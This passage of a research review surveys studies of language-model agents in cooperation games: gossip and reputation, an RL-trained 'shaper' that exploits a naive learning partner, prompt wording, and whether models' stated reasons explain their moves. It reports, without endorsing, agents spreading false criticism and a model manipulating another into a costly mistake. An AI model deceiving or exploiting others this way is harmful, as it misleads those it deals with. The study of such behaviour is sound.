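*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies communities where no two agents meet more than once, so nobody can repay a partner directly. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient gains more. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Each agent aims to maximise its own long-term payoff and sees the earlier messages before it acts. With these messages, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain. The main tests used a δ of 0.99.

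Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, the rates were as follows.

| Model | Help given with gossip |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% |
| o4-mini | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% |
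| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives than chat models, which sometimes cooperate when it is not in their interest. The averages support the claim about chat models better than the claim about reasoning models. The paper classes o4-mini, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and the reasoning version of DeepSeek as reasoning models. With gossip, these four helped 85% of the time on average and the four chat models 87%. Without gossip, the averages were 0% and 11%. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as backward induction requires, while some chat models kept helping.

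Helping generally increased with δ, especially among the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite in their versions with changing partners, where overall cooperation was also much lower. The results could differ because Zhu and colleagues' agents read judgments in words instead of bare records of moves, played with copies of the same model, and had a much longer future. Within Zhu and colleagues' study, replacing the messages with a 0 or a 1 also sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number meant good conduct, and even then some models did worse than with full messages.

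Communities could also partly protect themselves against defectors. Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always defected. In a harder test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the two defectors, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

### Models that shape a learning partner

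The models so far kept the same parameters throughout a game, though they could respond to what they had seen. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead trained pairs of language models by reinforcement learning while they played. Each agent was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, and received a reward for its own payoff. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as simpler selfish learners usually do, and each earned 1.00 a round.

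They then replaced one naive learner with a shaper, which they trained with a method adapted from M-FOS and its successor SHAPER. Each series had five matches of 20 rounds, and the shaper saw the last round and a running count of each outcome in the series.

After training, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation to a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Results were similar whether the naive learner started out more cooperative or less cooperative. Giving a naive learner the extra information about past outcomes did not by itself produce this exploitation.

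This outcome goes beyond extortion, in which cooperation is still the partner's best reply. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it was not responding well to its final partner. The result shows how a learning model can be led into a mistake that lowers its own payoff. It is weak evidence about partners that already know how to respond to defection, or about two shapers playing each other.

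In a second experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, but kept the naive learner's ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. All training runs reached mutual cooperation, and the naive learner earned 2.86 a round instead of 1.00. A selfish model can therefore learn to cooperate from a partner that makes cooperation worthwhile, much as a selfish learner did with amTFT. But the shaper no longer faced a dilemma, so the experiment does not show that selfish shapers would choose to teach cooperation.

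### Familiar games, prompts and stated reasons

Language models have probably encountered the Prisoner's Dilemma thousands of times in training. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the models' good results in it, along with the game's simplicity. The models' sharply different results in the Traveler's Dilemma fit this explanation. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar partners made memorised answers of little use in their tournaments. However, a model could still have memorised a general rule, such as to defect when few rounds are likely to remain. A selfish owner loses nothing if the model follows a memorised rule that suits the game, but memorisation would make the results less informative about dilemmas that nobody has labelled, such as how much fish to leave in a lake.

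The wording of the prompt also affects cooperation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It reports that reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains, but that several became more likely to reciprocate after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff across rounds. The reminder left the payoffs and the number of rounds unchanged, but it may have shifted the models' objective from the current round's payoff to the total. An experimenter who observes defection therefore has to check whether the model miscalculated or misunderstood what to maximise.

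When two copies of a model cooperate in every round, their moves do not show how either would treat a defector. Copies given the same prompt also tend to make the same choice, so they may both cooperate without either responding to the other. Jung and colleagues avoided these problems by having each model play 30-round matches against fixed strategies, some extortionate and some generous. Models trained to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate and so were easy to exploit. A high cooperation rate between copies of such a model would be misleading evidence of reciprocity.

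Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their moves. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and choosing an equilibrium strategy. Explicit appeals to reciprocity appeared only occasionally in the repeated games, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash. This pattern is consistent with a selfish objective, but the prompt had told the models to maximise their own points, so they might have given such reasons regardless of what determined their moves.

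Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' stated reasoning influences their decisions, partly because models behaved differently when they mentioned how long the game might last. In the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini models cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves where they mentioned this and 82% of those where they did not. In a tournament that kept reintroducing a random player, the difference was reversed, with cooperation in 93% of the moves that mentioned it and 14% of those that did not, though the second figure comes from only 22 moves. A model might also mention the ending mainly when its partner's behaviour has already given it a reason to defect. In one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end and still chose to cooperate to build trust.

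Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of causes. When Liu and colleagues replaced defections in the record with cooperation, the models' behaviour changed, so the record must have influenced it. Their test without written reasoning shows that producing the reasoning can also change the move, but not that the model acted for the reasons it wrote down. A researcher could test that by editing a single reason, such as a statement about the partner's intentions, and seeing whether the model chose a different move.
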